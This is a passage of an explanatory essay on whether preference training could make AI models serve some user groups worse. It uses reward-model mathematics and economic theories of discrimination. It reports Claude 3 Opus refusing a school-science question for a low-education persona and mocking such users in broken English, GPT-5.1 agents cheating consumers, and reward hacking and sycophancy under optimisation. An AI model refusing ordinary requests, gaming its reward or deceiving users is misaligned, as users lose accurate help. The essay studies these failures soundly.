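# Could Preference Training Teach AI Models to Give Some Groups of Users Worse Answers?

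## Preference training and two economic accounts of discrimination

Preference training is the stage in which developers train an AI language model to produce answers that people, or AI systems standing in for people, judge to be better. Researchers have found that some models give certain groups of users worse answers than they give other people who ask the same thing. Whether preference training contributes to that difference is an open question. Much of the vocabulary for discussing this question comes from economics, where theories of discrimination separate dislike of a group from guesses about its members.

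In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions, with a short biography of the supposed user before each one. One school-science question was about the day of the menstrual cycle on which ovulation usually occurs. When the biography described a villager with little schooling who fished and repaired old cars, Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, declined to answer. It said the question was unrelated to the interests the user had mentioned, and suggested asking a doctor and changing the subject. The same model answered correctly for all the other users and when there was no biography. Another biography in the study described a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate. Such biographies are group cues, meaning anything in a conversation that lets a model guess a user's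 group, including a name or a dialect.

Across the study's two sets of questions, Claude 3 Opus refused to answer 10.9% of the time when the biography described a foreign user with little schooling, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. Neither trait had this effect alone. The rate was 3.01% for Americans with little schooling and 3.77% for well-educated foreigners. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone. The biographies were caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede, and few real users describe themselves in such detail.

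They suspect that preference training is part of the cause. Raters who know little about a topic may favour answers that confirm what they already believe, and training may discourage a model from answering people it might mislead. But their experiment used finished models, so it could not isolate the effect of preference training.

### From a rater's choice to a model's answer

Before preference training starts, a model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing and, usually, to imitate answers that people wrote as demonstrations. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers add preference training because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

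Developers generate two answers to a prompt and ask a rater which is better. The rater may be a paid annotator, a user or another AI model. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset called PRISM, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The rater may have known the right name or may simply have liked the longer and more careful reply, and the choice alone does not show which.

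Many such choices go into a reward model, which gives any answer a score. It is often a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects the scores to the choices. For a prompt *x* and two answers A and B with scores *r*(*x*, A) and *r*(*x*, B), it gives

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

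The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1, and 88% when A leads by 2.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If raters pick A over B nine times in ten, A's fitted score is about 2.2 higher than B's, compared with only 0.4 higher if they pick A six times in ten. The formula can therefore produce the same small gap whether the two answers are about equally good or one is much better and the raters can't tell.

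It also does not depend on the absolute level of the scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. The reward model learns how far apart the scores of answers to the same prompt are, and the gap between a good answer's score and a bad one's is the reward for quality.

The remaining step changes the language model itself. A model's policy is its distribution over possible answers, and the base policy is that distribution before preference training changes it. Training raises the probability of high-scoring answers but charges a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal for each prompt as

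$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the average score of the answers *y* that the policy π produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the base policy. The number β is the optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the cheaper it becomes to move. The ideal solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

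The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its score, then divides by *Z*(*x*) so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the base policy gives a good answer and a bad one equally often, and the good one scores 2.2 higher. The good answer's share rises to 75% with β at 0.5, 90% with β at 1, and 99% with β at 2. An answer with zero probability under the base policy stays at zero, so in this idealised form training only shifts probability among answers the model could already give.

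Real training approaches this solution in small steps. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the recorded choices. The penalty exists because a reward model is an imperfect measure of what people want. A policy optimised too hard against it drifts towards answers that score well without being good, such as padded or repetitive ones, which is a form of reward hacking.

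In 2026, human choices are one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback alongside automatic checks, used mostly for mathematics and code, and rubrics, which are explicit criteria that an AI judge applies to an answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of models, describes dropping the conventional reward model. Simple programs check the tasks that are easy to verify, and the model itself judges the rest against rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations. But Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid crowd workers.

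This mix matters for differences between users. A program that checks the answer to a sum against the known solution gives the same mark whoever asked. Advice and open-ended explanations can seldom be checked this way, so a person or an AI model has to judge them. Liu and colleagues warn that an AI judge can bring its own biases.

### Dislike and inference

If raters' choices track quality less closely for one group's questions, preference training might teach a model to put less effort into that group's answers, even if nobody involved dislikes the group. Economists have studied a similar problem in the labour market, where employers may treat groups unequally whether or not they are prejudiced.

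Gary Becker's 1957 account explains discrimination by prejudice. This is taste-based discrimination, which means treating a group worse because of dislike for it, even at a cost. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) summarises his model, in which employers have a distaste for employing Black workers, although Black and white workers are equally productive. Suppose a worker produces 30 dollars' worth of goods an hour, and an employer's distaste is equivalent to losing 5 dollars an hour. This employer will pay a white worker up to 30 dollars an hour but a Black worker only up to 25. If a Black worker asks for 27, the employer will turn them away and forgo 3 dollars an hour in profit.

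Kenneth Arrow objected to the theory that this cost should make the wage difference fade in a competitive market. An employer without the distaste would hire the worker at 27, make more money and in time drive the prejudiced firms out. In later models, the difference can persist because looking for work takes time. If some employers refuse to hire Black workers at full pay, a Black worker gains less from continuing to search and will accept a lower offer, so even employers with no prejudice can offer less.

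Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, put missing information in the place of dislike. Statistical discrimination, as Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, define it, is the use of characteristics that a decision-maker can observe as a proxy for ones that it cannot observe but that matter to the outcome. In their version of the model, an employer sees a worker's group *j* and a signal θ, such as a test result. The signal equals the worker's true skill *q* plus random noise. Skill in the group has mean μ and variance σ², the noise has mean zero and variance σ<sub>ε</sub>², and both follow normal distributions. The employer's best estimate of skill is

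$$E(q \mid \theta) = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^2 + \sigma_{\varepsilon j}^2}\,\theta + \frac{\sigma_{\varepsilon j}^2}{\sigma_j^2 + \sigma_{\varepsilon j}^2}\,\mu_j$$

This estimate is a weighted average of the individual's signal and the group's mean. The noisier the signal, the more weight the group's mean gets.

Suppose two groups have the same distribution of skill, with a mean of 50 and a variance of 100. The noise in the employer's signal of skill has a variance of 25 in the first group and 100 in the second, perhaps because the employer's test suits the first group's native language. The employer then gives the signal a weight of 100/125, or 0.8, for the first group and 100/200, or 0.5, for the second.

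| Signal | Estimated skill, noise variance 25 | Estimated skill, noise variance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 66 | 60 |

The employer gives two applicants who both score 70 estimates of 66 and 60, though it dislikes neither and makes the best use of what it knows. At a score of 30, the applicant from the noisier group gets the higher estimate. If both groups instead have a noise variance of 25 but their means are 50 and 40, the estimates at a score of 70 are 66 and 64, and the applicant from the group with the lower mean gets the lower estimate at every score.

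In the example with unequal noise, the two groups earn the same on average because the noisier group gains at low signals what it loses at high ones. Fang and Moro describe several additions to the model under which the noisier group does worse. If employers are averse to risk, they pay the noisier group less, because the variance in skill that remains after they see the signal is 50 for that group and 20 for the clearer one. When applicants outnumber jobs, most of the jobs go to the clearer group because it has most of the highest skill estimates. And when workers choose how much skill to acquire, those in the noisier group acquire less, since an extra point of skill raises their expected pay by only 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the clearer group. An AI model in training could face a similar incentive if improving its answers to one group raised its reward by less.

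Phelps assumes that the employer holds correct beliefs about both groups. Onuchic reviews newer work on inaccurate statistical discrimination, which is based on false beliefs about the groups. For example, an employer might read a 70 as a 60 because it wrongly thinks the applicant's test was noisy.

Either account could explain the refusal to answer the villager's question about ovulation. The refusal would resemble Becker's case if the model was less likely to answer users with little schooling, regardless of what that implied about their needs and even when refusing lowered its reward. This would hold whether or not a language model can dislike anyone. The refusal would resemble Phelps's case if the model used the biography to predict whether an answer would help or mislead the user. If the biography was a poor predictor, this would be inaccurate statistical discrimination. Another refusal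 that Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote sounds like inference. Claude called the terminology too far from the user's life in a small village and added, "I would not want to guess and possibly mislead you." But a model's stated reason is weak evidence about what produced its answer. A measured gap between groups is also not enough to distinguish dislike from inference, because both can produce the same refusal.

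### Worse answers and merely different ones

Guessing who is asking can also help the user. Suppose a twelve-year-old and a nursing student both ask when ovulation occurs, and a model, judging by how each of them writes, gives the child two short sentences and the student the names of the hormones. If both learn that ovulation usually falls around the middle of the cycle, neither has lost anything. This is tailoring, which means changing vocabulary, length or examples to suit a user without lowering answer quality. A quality gap is a difference in accuracy, completeness or willingness to answer between groups of users who ask the same thing, like the one that left the villager with no answer about ovulation.

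A reply can be demeaning in tone and still give the right answer. In the same study, Claude correctly told a user with little schooling that the chart was a bar graph, but it did so in imitation broken English.

Some audits have found differences in how models answer different groups, but no loss of access. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 refused none of 30 career-advice prompts for any of eight identity groups, but its average politeness score was 0.27 for older immigrant women and 0.43 for older immigrant men. Models have little reason to refuse anyone career advice, so the result may not apply to medicine or weapons, where Claude's refusals clustered. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) covers five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A user's stated identity changed the length of their answers but did not weaken their safety warnings. A shorter answer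 may be clearer, or it may omit a step the user needed, so length alone doesn't show whether an answer is worse.

Writing help is a harder case. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) varied the fluency of the English in real users' requests for writing help and gave the resulting prompts to 34 open-weight models. The models did not copy misspellings into their answers, but they did mirror the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the prompt, and overall answer quality differed substantially between the least and the most fluent prompts. Mirroring may be harmless tailoring when someone wants a fact explained, but a person who writes halting English and asks for a job application letter probably wants better English than their own, so mirroring gives them a worse letter.

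## How unequal feedback could lower answer quality for one group

In Phelps's model, an employer judges workers by a noisy signal of their skill. In preference training, raters judge the language model's answers, so the model is more like the worker than the employer.

### The model in the worker's place

Lundberg and Startz (1983), in *Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets*, asked how much workers invest in their skills when employers can judge some groups' skills more accurately than others'. In their model, as Fang and Moro present it, a worker's skill is *q* = *a* + *bX*, where *a* is the worker's initial ability, *X* is investment, such as time spent in training, and *b* is the skill that each unit of investment adds. Investing costs *cX*²/2, so each unit costs more than the last. As in Phelps's model, the employer sees a noisy signal of the worker's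 skill and pays a wage equal to the skill it expects.

An extra unit of investment raises skill by *b*, but it raises expected pay by only *b* times the weight that the employer gives the signal. The extra unit costs *cX*. Workers invest up to the point where the gain and the cost are equal, which for group *j* is

$$X_j^* = \frac{b}{c}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_{\varepsilon j}^2}$$

where σ² is the variance of starting ability and σ<sub>εj</sub>² is the variance of the noise in the group's signal. Let *b*/*c* and σ² both be 1. A group whose signal has a noise variance of 0.25 invests 0.8, and a group with a noise variance of 1 invests 0.5. With a perfect signal, both would invest 1. The two groups started with the same abilities, but an employer who now expects less skill from the noisier group is right.

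In preference training, the raters' approval corresponds to pay, and the quality of an answer to skill. If raters can seldom tell a good answer from a bad one when a certain group is asking, approval hardly rises with quality, and training does little to improve the model's answers to that group. A worker belongs to the group that the employer sees and loses pay by investing less, whereas a model serves every group, so it could invest 0.8 in one group's answers and 0.5 in another's, and the users would bear the loss. The model would also need some way to tell the groups apart, while workers already know which group they belong to.

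It is less obvious what a model invests. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) treats a trained model as an agent that divides a limited budget of computation among several dimensions of quality, only some of which its evaluators measure. The agent gives each measured dimension a weight of λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* and each unmeasured one a weight of (1 − λ)*w*, where *w* is the dimension's true value, *r* is the reward attached to it, and λ is how far reward, rather than the true goal, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that such an agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured dimensions. They adapt the result from a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which employees shift their effort towards tasks that are easy to measure.

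Wang and Huang's analysis suggests what a quality gap might look like, although they do not discuss groups of users. Suppose raters can check the facts in answers to one group's questions, but can judge only how friendly and well organised the answers to another group's questions are. The second group would then get friendly, well-organised answers with more mistakes. The proof assumes that the AI model behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum under a fixed budget, and how well that describes a real language model is an empirical question.

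### Buyers who cannot check what they get

People face a similar problem when they buy what economists call credence goods, services whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards. A driver who pays for new brakes usually can't tell whether the old ones had worn out, or even whether the mechanic installed new ones. The seller can supply too little, supply more than the buyer needs, or charge for something it never supplied.

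*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) tested whether taxi drivers in Athens treated customers who seemed uninformed worse than others. Five experimenters took 348 rides on 16 routes, travelling in groups of three but in separate taxis. In each group, the first passenger named the destination in Greek, the second also said in Greek that he did not know the city, and the third said the same as the second in English. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports that drivers took the two passengers who said they did not know the city on detours about twice as long as the first passenger's. Drivers also overcharged about 20% of the English speakers, compared with about 5% of the Greek speakers. Most drivers took a reasonable route and charged the right fare.

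Drivers had a small but clear incentive to take detours. In a working paper of the same title, based on the first 174 rides, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) estimate that a driver earned 0.37 euros from a minute's detour in the daytime and 0.16 euros from a minute in a traffic jam. Dislike of foreigners cannot explain the detours, because drivers also took them with Greek passengers who didn't know the city. It could explain some of the overcharging, because passengers who spoke English revealed both that they were foreign and that they probably didn't know the Greek fare rules.

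The drivers knew what they were doing and kept the money, while the argument for a quality gap doesn't assume that a model knows or intends anything. But in both cases, a provider that can guess from a sentence or two that a customer won't notice poor quality has less incentive to supply good quality.

Language models have also played the seller in experiments. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) describes a simulated market in which a consumer has either a big problem or a small one, and a solution is worth 10 points. An expert knows which problem it is and can use a treatment that costs the expert 6 points and solves both kinds, or one that costs 2 points and solves only the small one. In the basic version, the consumer cannot verify which treatment the expert used. Experts played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 tended to cheat when they had no instruction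 to care about anyone else, and still did after 16 rounds. They rarely cheated when told to value equal outcomes or total welfare. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), AI experts who served human consumers earned substantially more than human experts did, at the consumers' expense.

The instructions included these models' payoffs, so the experiments do not test whether training would teach a model to behave this way. All the consumers were also equally uninformed, so the models had no chance to cheat uninformed consumers while treating informed ones well, as some of the Athens drivers did.

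### From reward to the share of good answers

The analogies with workers and taxi drivers suggest an incentive, but they don't show how much a training process would respond to it. Shapira and colleagues prove a result that makes this calculable. They were studying sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief, but the theorem holds for any feature *g* of an answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

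The left side is how much training changes the feature's average. The right side is the covariance between the feature and the exponentiated reward over the base policy's answers. Training therefore makes a feature more common exactly when the feature is positively correlated with *e*<sup>βr</sup> among those answers.

Since the theorem applies to each prompt, it also applies separately to the prompts that each group of users writes. Shapira and colleagues do not take this step, and the comparison of groups that follows is an extension of their work. Let *g* be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and let *p* be the share of good answers under the base policy. The change in that share is then

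$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{good}} - m_{\text{bad}})}{Z(x)}$$

where *m* is the average of *e*<sup>βr</sup> among good answers or among bad ones.

Suppose three groups ask the same questions, the base policy answers 60% of them correctly for every group, and β is 2. Bad answers score 0, and the score of good answers depends on the group. In the first group, good answers score 0.8, so their exponentiated reward is *e*<sup>1.6</sup>, or 4.95, compared with 1 for bad answers. *Z* is 0.6 × 4.95 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.37. The share of correct answers rises by 0.6 × 0.4 × 3.95 / 3.37, or 0.28, from 60% to 88%. The table gives the same calculation for the other groups and shows how often raters must pick the good answer for the Bradley-Terry formula to produce each reward.

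| Reward for quality | How often raters pick the good answer | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 69% | 60% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| −0.2 | 45% | 60% | 50% |

Training improves the answers for both groups whose reward for quality is positive, but it creates a gap of 19 percentage points between them. A developer who compared answers before and after training separately for each group would see both improve and could miss the gap.

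A group's answers get worse in absolute terms only if its raters favour bad answers, perhaps because those answers confirm what the raters already believe. If the raters chose at random, quality would not change. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find the same boundary for rewards from automatic checks that sometimes err. In their analysis, a model keeps improving as long as the check is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one. It stays the same if both are equally likely to pass, and gets worse if wrong answers are more likely to pass. When they trained a small model to write Python code and added errors to its rewards, its accuracy on new problems changed from rising to falling at about the predicted point.

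The condition is stricter than a comparison of average scores because exponentiation gives the highest scores extra weight. Suppose every good answer scores 0.2, while nine in ten bad answers score 0 and the tenth, which is long and confident, scores 1.5. Bad answers then average only 0.15. But with β at 2, training amplifies the long, confident ones so much that the share of good answers falls from 60% to 43%. A group could therefore get worse answers after training even though its good answers score higher on average.

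Shapira and colleagues tested the theorem's prediction about direction, but only for sycophancy. They used public reward models to score answers that agreed with a mistake in the user's question and answers that corrected it. Agreement scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. They then applied optimisation pressure in another way, by sampling several answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the rest.

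### Stronger pressure, slower learning and cancelling constants

The size of the gap also depends on the optimisation pressure. The next table repeats the example at four values of β.

| β | Correct, reward for quality 0.8 | Correct, reward for quality 0.2 | Correct, reward for quality −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 65% | 55% |
| 2 | 88% | 69% | 50% |
| 4 | 97% | 77% | 40% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 92% | 17% |

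The gap between the first two columns of results grows and then shrinks, because the first group runs out of room to improve while the second is still catching up. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. However, their main analysis leaves out the penalty for moving away from the base policy. With that penalty and a fixed β, the group with the weaker reward stays behind permanently. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when there is a penalty or a limit on training time. Developers can't just raise β until everyone catches up, because raising it too far leads to reward hacking.

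Training time matters even if raters rank answers correctly for both groups. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that learning is very slow when the reward has low variance across the answers a model is likely to give, however accurately the reward model ranks them. In the worked example, this variance is 0.15 for the group whose reward for quality is 0.8 and 0.01 for the group whose reward for quality is 0.2, a sixteenfold difference. If training stops early, the second group may not even reach its 69%. Razin and colleagues did not study groups of users. Their proof concerns the average variance over all the training prompts, so learning about one group might also speed up learning about another.

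A reward model might instead give every answer to one group's prompts a lower score, good and bad alike. That creates no incentive at all. If *k* is the amount added to each score, then

$$e^{\beta(r+k)} = e^{\beta k}\,e^{\beta r}$$

The factor *e*<sup>βk</sup> appears in every answer's weight and also in *Z*, so it cancels. If the reward model scores all of one group's answers 5 points lower, training still produces the same answers for that group. A lower average score is therefore not enough to conclude that training would treat the group worse. Auditors also have to compare the gap between the scores of good and bad answers for each group.

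Some training methods reduce differences in that distance too. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), where "group" means several answers to one prompt, subtracts the average score of those answers from each score and then divides by their standard deviation. If scores varied only with quality, the division would make small and large rewards for quality equal, and the model would have the same incentive to improve its answers for each group of users. But scores also vary with length, style and other features. If these other features contribute a standard deviation of 0.5, the rewards for quality of 0.8 and 0.2 become about 1.26 and 0.39, and their ratio falls only from 4 to about 3.2.

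### When a gap would open

Unequal feedback can produce a quality gap only when the conversation contains a group cue, the reward for quality differs between the groups, the reward model has learned that difference, and the base policy gives substantial probability to more than one answer.

A model can learn to give one group worse answers without explicitly guessing who is asking. A dialect or a stated occupation changes the prompt, and training can reward answers to prompts with that cue differently from answers to the same question without it. By contrast, if raters can't judge answers about tax law, training will do less to improve those answers for everyone who asks about it. A group that asks about tax law more often would then get worse answers on average, but not worse answers than other people get to the same question.

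The base policy's uncertainty enters through the term *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when good and bad answers are equally likely. If the base policy is right 98% of the time instead of 60%, and β is 2, the groups with rewards for quality of 0.8 and 0.2 get right answers 99.6% and 98.7% of the time, a gap of less than one percentage point. The gap would therefore be almost zero on easy questions but could be large on questions that the model only sometimes gets right. As models improve, the questions they are unsure of get harder, so any large gap would move to harder questions.

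Finally, the difference in raters' choices has to produce a difference in the reward model's scores. Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model with unlimited data, which reproduces the raters' choices exactly. A real one learns from a limited number of comparisons and may not distinguish the groups. Suppose 90% of the comparisons come from a group whose raters pick the good answer 69% of the time, and 10% from a group whose raters pick it 55% of the time. A reward model that ignores who asked learns from a mixture in which raters pick the good answer about 68% of the time. It gives both groups a reward for quality of about 0.74, and both end up with 87% correct answers. The smaller group gains 18 points because the reward model learns mostly from the larger group's more accurate choices, while the larger group loses about one point. A more powerful reward model that better predicted each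 group's choices would remove this protection.

A reward from an automatic check should not have this problem, since it does not depend on who asked. If the checker gives 1 to a share *t* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, and 0 to the rest, a correct answer gets *t* − *f* more reward on average than a wrong one. That difference is the same for every group as long as the checker's error rates are the same for every group.

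A checker may still reject correct answers more often for one group than for another. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. Checkers had usually rejected these because of differences in language, formatting or notation. For example, a checker might never pass a wrong answer but reject 10% of correct answers in English and 40% of correct answers in another language, where people write decimals with a comma. If a passed answer receives a reward of 1 and a rejected one receives 0, correct answers receive an average of 0.9 in English and 0.6 in the other language. A programmer can fix this by making the checker accept both notations, but there is no equally simple fix when raters can't recognise a good answer.

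### A loop that could sustain itself

So far, the difference in feedback has come from outside the AI model. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) shows how low expectations of a group can produce the behaviour that confirms them, even when the groups start out identical. In the paper's economic model, workers decide whether to invest in becoming qualified for a demanding job. Employers see only a test score, which tends to be higher for qualified workers. If employers believe that few members of a group are qualified, they require a higher score from members of that group before promoting them.

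Suppose promotion is worth 1 to a worker, and becoming qualified costs 0.3 for 20% of each group, 0.4 for another 40%, and 0.6 for the remaining 40%. Test scores θ run from 0 to 1, with density 2θ for qualified workers and 2(1 − θ) for unqualified ones. An employer gains as much by promoting a qualified worker as it loses by promoting an unqualified one. It then does best to promote workers who score at least one minus the share of their group that it believes is qualified.

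| Share the employer believes qualified | Score it demands | Chance of promotion if qualified | Chance of promotion if not | Gain from becoming qualified | Share who become qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 84% | 36% | 0.48 | 60% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 36% | 4% | 0.32 | 20% |

Both beliefs are correct. When employers expect 60% of a group to be qualified, the gain from qualifying is 0.48, which covers the cost for the 60% who can qualify for 0.4 or less. When they expect 20%, the gain is 0.32, which covers the cost only for the 20% who can qualify for 0.3. Two identical groups can stay at these different rates indefinitely, because employers who look at the evidence will find that it matches what they expected.

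A similar loop could arise in AI training through the comparison data. Suppose a model gives one group weak answers, and its developer then collects new comparisons from conversations with that group. Both answers in a pair will often be weak, so raters will seldom see a good answer next to a bad one. The next reward model will then learn little about what a good answer to these users looks like, and the next round of training will leave their answers weak. Users could reinforce the loop by giving up on hard questions or no longer reporting mistakes. There is no direct evidence that any of this happens, and a developer could break the loop fairly easily by having experts write good answers to that group's questions and including them in the comparisons.

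Coate and Loury mainly studied whether affirmative action would break the loop in hiring, and they find that it sometimes does. But if employers still expect little of a group, they can promote its members at the required rate by lowering the score they demand, and workers who expect promotion either way have less reason to become qualified. A developer could make a similar mistake by grading answers to one group more generously. Adding the same bonus to all of them has no effect, because it cancels out when those answers are compared, and giving weak answers nearly full marks further reduces the reward for quality.

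### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues derive a more precise correction for sycophancy. They look for a policy that agrees with users' false beliefs no more often than the base policy does but is otherwise as close as possible, in KL divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced. There is exactly one such policy for each prompt. Training reaches it by subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with the false belief, where

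$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

and *m* is again the average of *e*<sup>βr</sup>, here among the agreeing answers and the correcting ones. If every agreeing answer scores 0.2 more than every correcting one, the penalty is 0.2, just enough to cancel the advantage. If correcting answers already do better, the penalty is zero and training goes ahead as usual. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would cost too much and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one shared penalty.

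The same rule, applied to answer quality, would help only the group whose answers get worse. If that group's reward for quality is −0.2, a penalty of 0.2 on bad answers brings its share of correct answers back from 50% to 60%. The group that rose from 60% to 69% would get no correction, although it ended up 19 points behind the best-served group. To close that gap, a developer would have to replace the constraint with one that compares groups, for example by requiring both to reach 88%. By the same mathematics, the smallest change that achieves this is a bonus of 0.6 for good answers to prompts from the group at 69%, which raises its reward for quality from 0.2 to 0.8. Shapira and colleagues do not propose this version, which would be more demanding for a developer than theirs.

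Setting the right bonus for each group would require knowing which prompts come from which group, at least during training. It would also require enough data from every group, and the groups that need a bonus may be small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, examine a method that trains a separate reward model for each group and then optimises for whichever group gets the least reward. They find that it performs poorly when that group is a minority, and they get better results with a reward model that also learns what the groups' judgements have in common. Another method, in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), scores each answer relative to the reward structure of its own preference group, so that majority preferences do not dominate. Both methods aim to give people more of what they prefer, so neither would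 help where raters in a group prefer wrong answers.

The hardest requirement to meet is a detector of good answers. To penalise sycophancy, a developer needs to know which beliefs are false and whether an answer agrees with them. Shapira and colleagues suggest that another AI model or a small classifier could judge agreement, but they warn that any detector will make errors and a model trained against it may learn to exploit them. A detector of good answers would have to recognise accurate and complete answers to the same prompts where raters could not. A developer with a reliable detector of this kind could use it as the reward for everyone and would not need a correction.

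Hiding the group cue from the reward model avoids the need for such a detector. A program could rewrite every prompt in standard English and remove the biography before the reward model scored the answers, so that both groups would get the same pooled reward for quality, about 0.74. But the reward would then no longer depend on whether an explanation suited a twelve-year-old or a nursing student, so training would no longer encourage the model to tailor its answers.

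## What raters can check and how their backgrounds matter

Unequal feedback can create a quality gap only if raters recognise good answers more often for some users than for others. The main reason this might not happen is that paid raters usually judge answers to strangers' prompts. If a nurse and a fisherman both ask when ovulation occurs, the same rater may judge both pairs of answers, with the same knowledge of the subject each time.

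Suppose a rater can check a share *v* of answer pairs, always picks the good answer in those, and guesses in the rest. The rater then picks the good answer with probability (1 + *v*)/2, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward for quality of

$$\ln\frac{1+v}{1-v}$$

The rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 in the earlier examples correspond to raters who can check 38% and 10% of pairs. A quality gap can arise only if this share, *v*, differs between people asking the same question.

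### How checking could depend on who asks

Some raters judge replies to prompts they wrote themselves. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected data this way for an early assistant. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, asked for help with any text-based task, and at each step chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. Anthropic mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. A crowdworker with a chemistry degree who asks about a reaction can check more of the replies than one who left school at 16. The two probably word their prompts differently too, so a reward model could learn to reward quality more when a prompt is worded like the chemistry graduate's.

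The same is true of feedback from ordinary users and of Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors enter their own prompts and vote between two models' answers. But crowdworkers are a narrow group, and they can avoid topics they know they can't judge. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers in their own conversations. If experts graded the same answers for accuracy, researchers could look for the effect there, though many of the conversations concern values, where accuracy is hard to define.

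Language also links raters to askers, because raters must be able to read the prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons by raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. If a developer paid its Hindi-speaking raters less, or gave them less time, *v* would be lower for Hindi prompts. The reward model could easily detect the group cue, since it is in every word of the prompt. Nothing suggests that Meta treated its Hindi-speaking raters this way.

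A topic can also be hard to check and more common in one group's questions, like tax law in the earlier example. This creates a quality gap only if the reward model fails to separate the topic from the group's way of writing. Suppose raters pick the good answer 55% of the time on tax and 69% of the time on everything else, and tax makes up 80% of the questions in one dialect and 20% in another. A reward model that detected the dialect but not the topic would learn from choices that are right 57.8% of the time for the first dialect and 66.2% for the second. Its rewards for quality would be 0.31 and 0.67, even for identical questions. With β at 2 and 60% correct answers at the start, speakers of the first dialect would end up with 74% correct answers and speakers of the second with 85%. Reward models can probably detect a topic at least as easily as a dialect, so any real effect should be smaller.

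Finally, raters may expect less of an answer because of how the asker writes. Someone who reads a question in halting English might decide that two sentences are enough and pass over an answer they can see is more complete. The evidence on human raters is indirect. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which more conservative raters judged texts in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, to be more toxic than other raters did. But they were judging the texts themselves, not answers to the people who wrote them.

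### How often people miss errors

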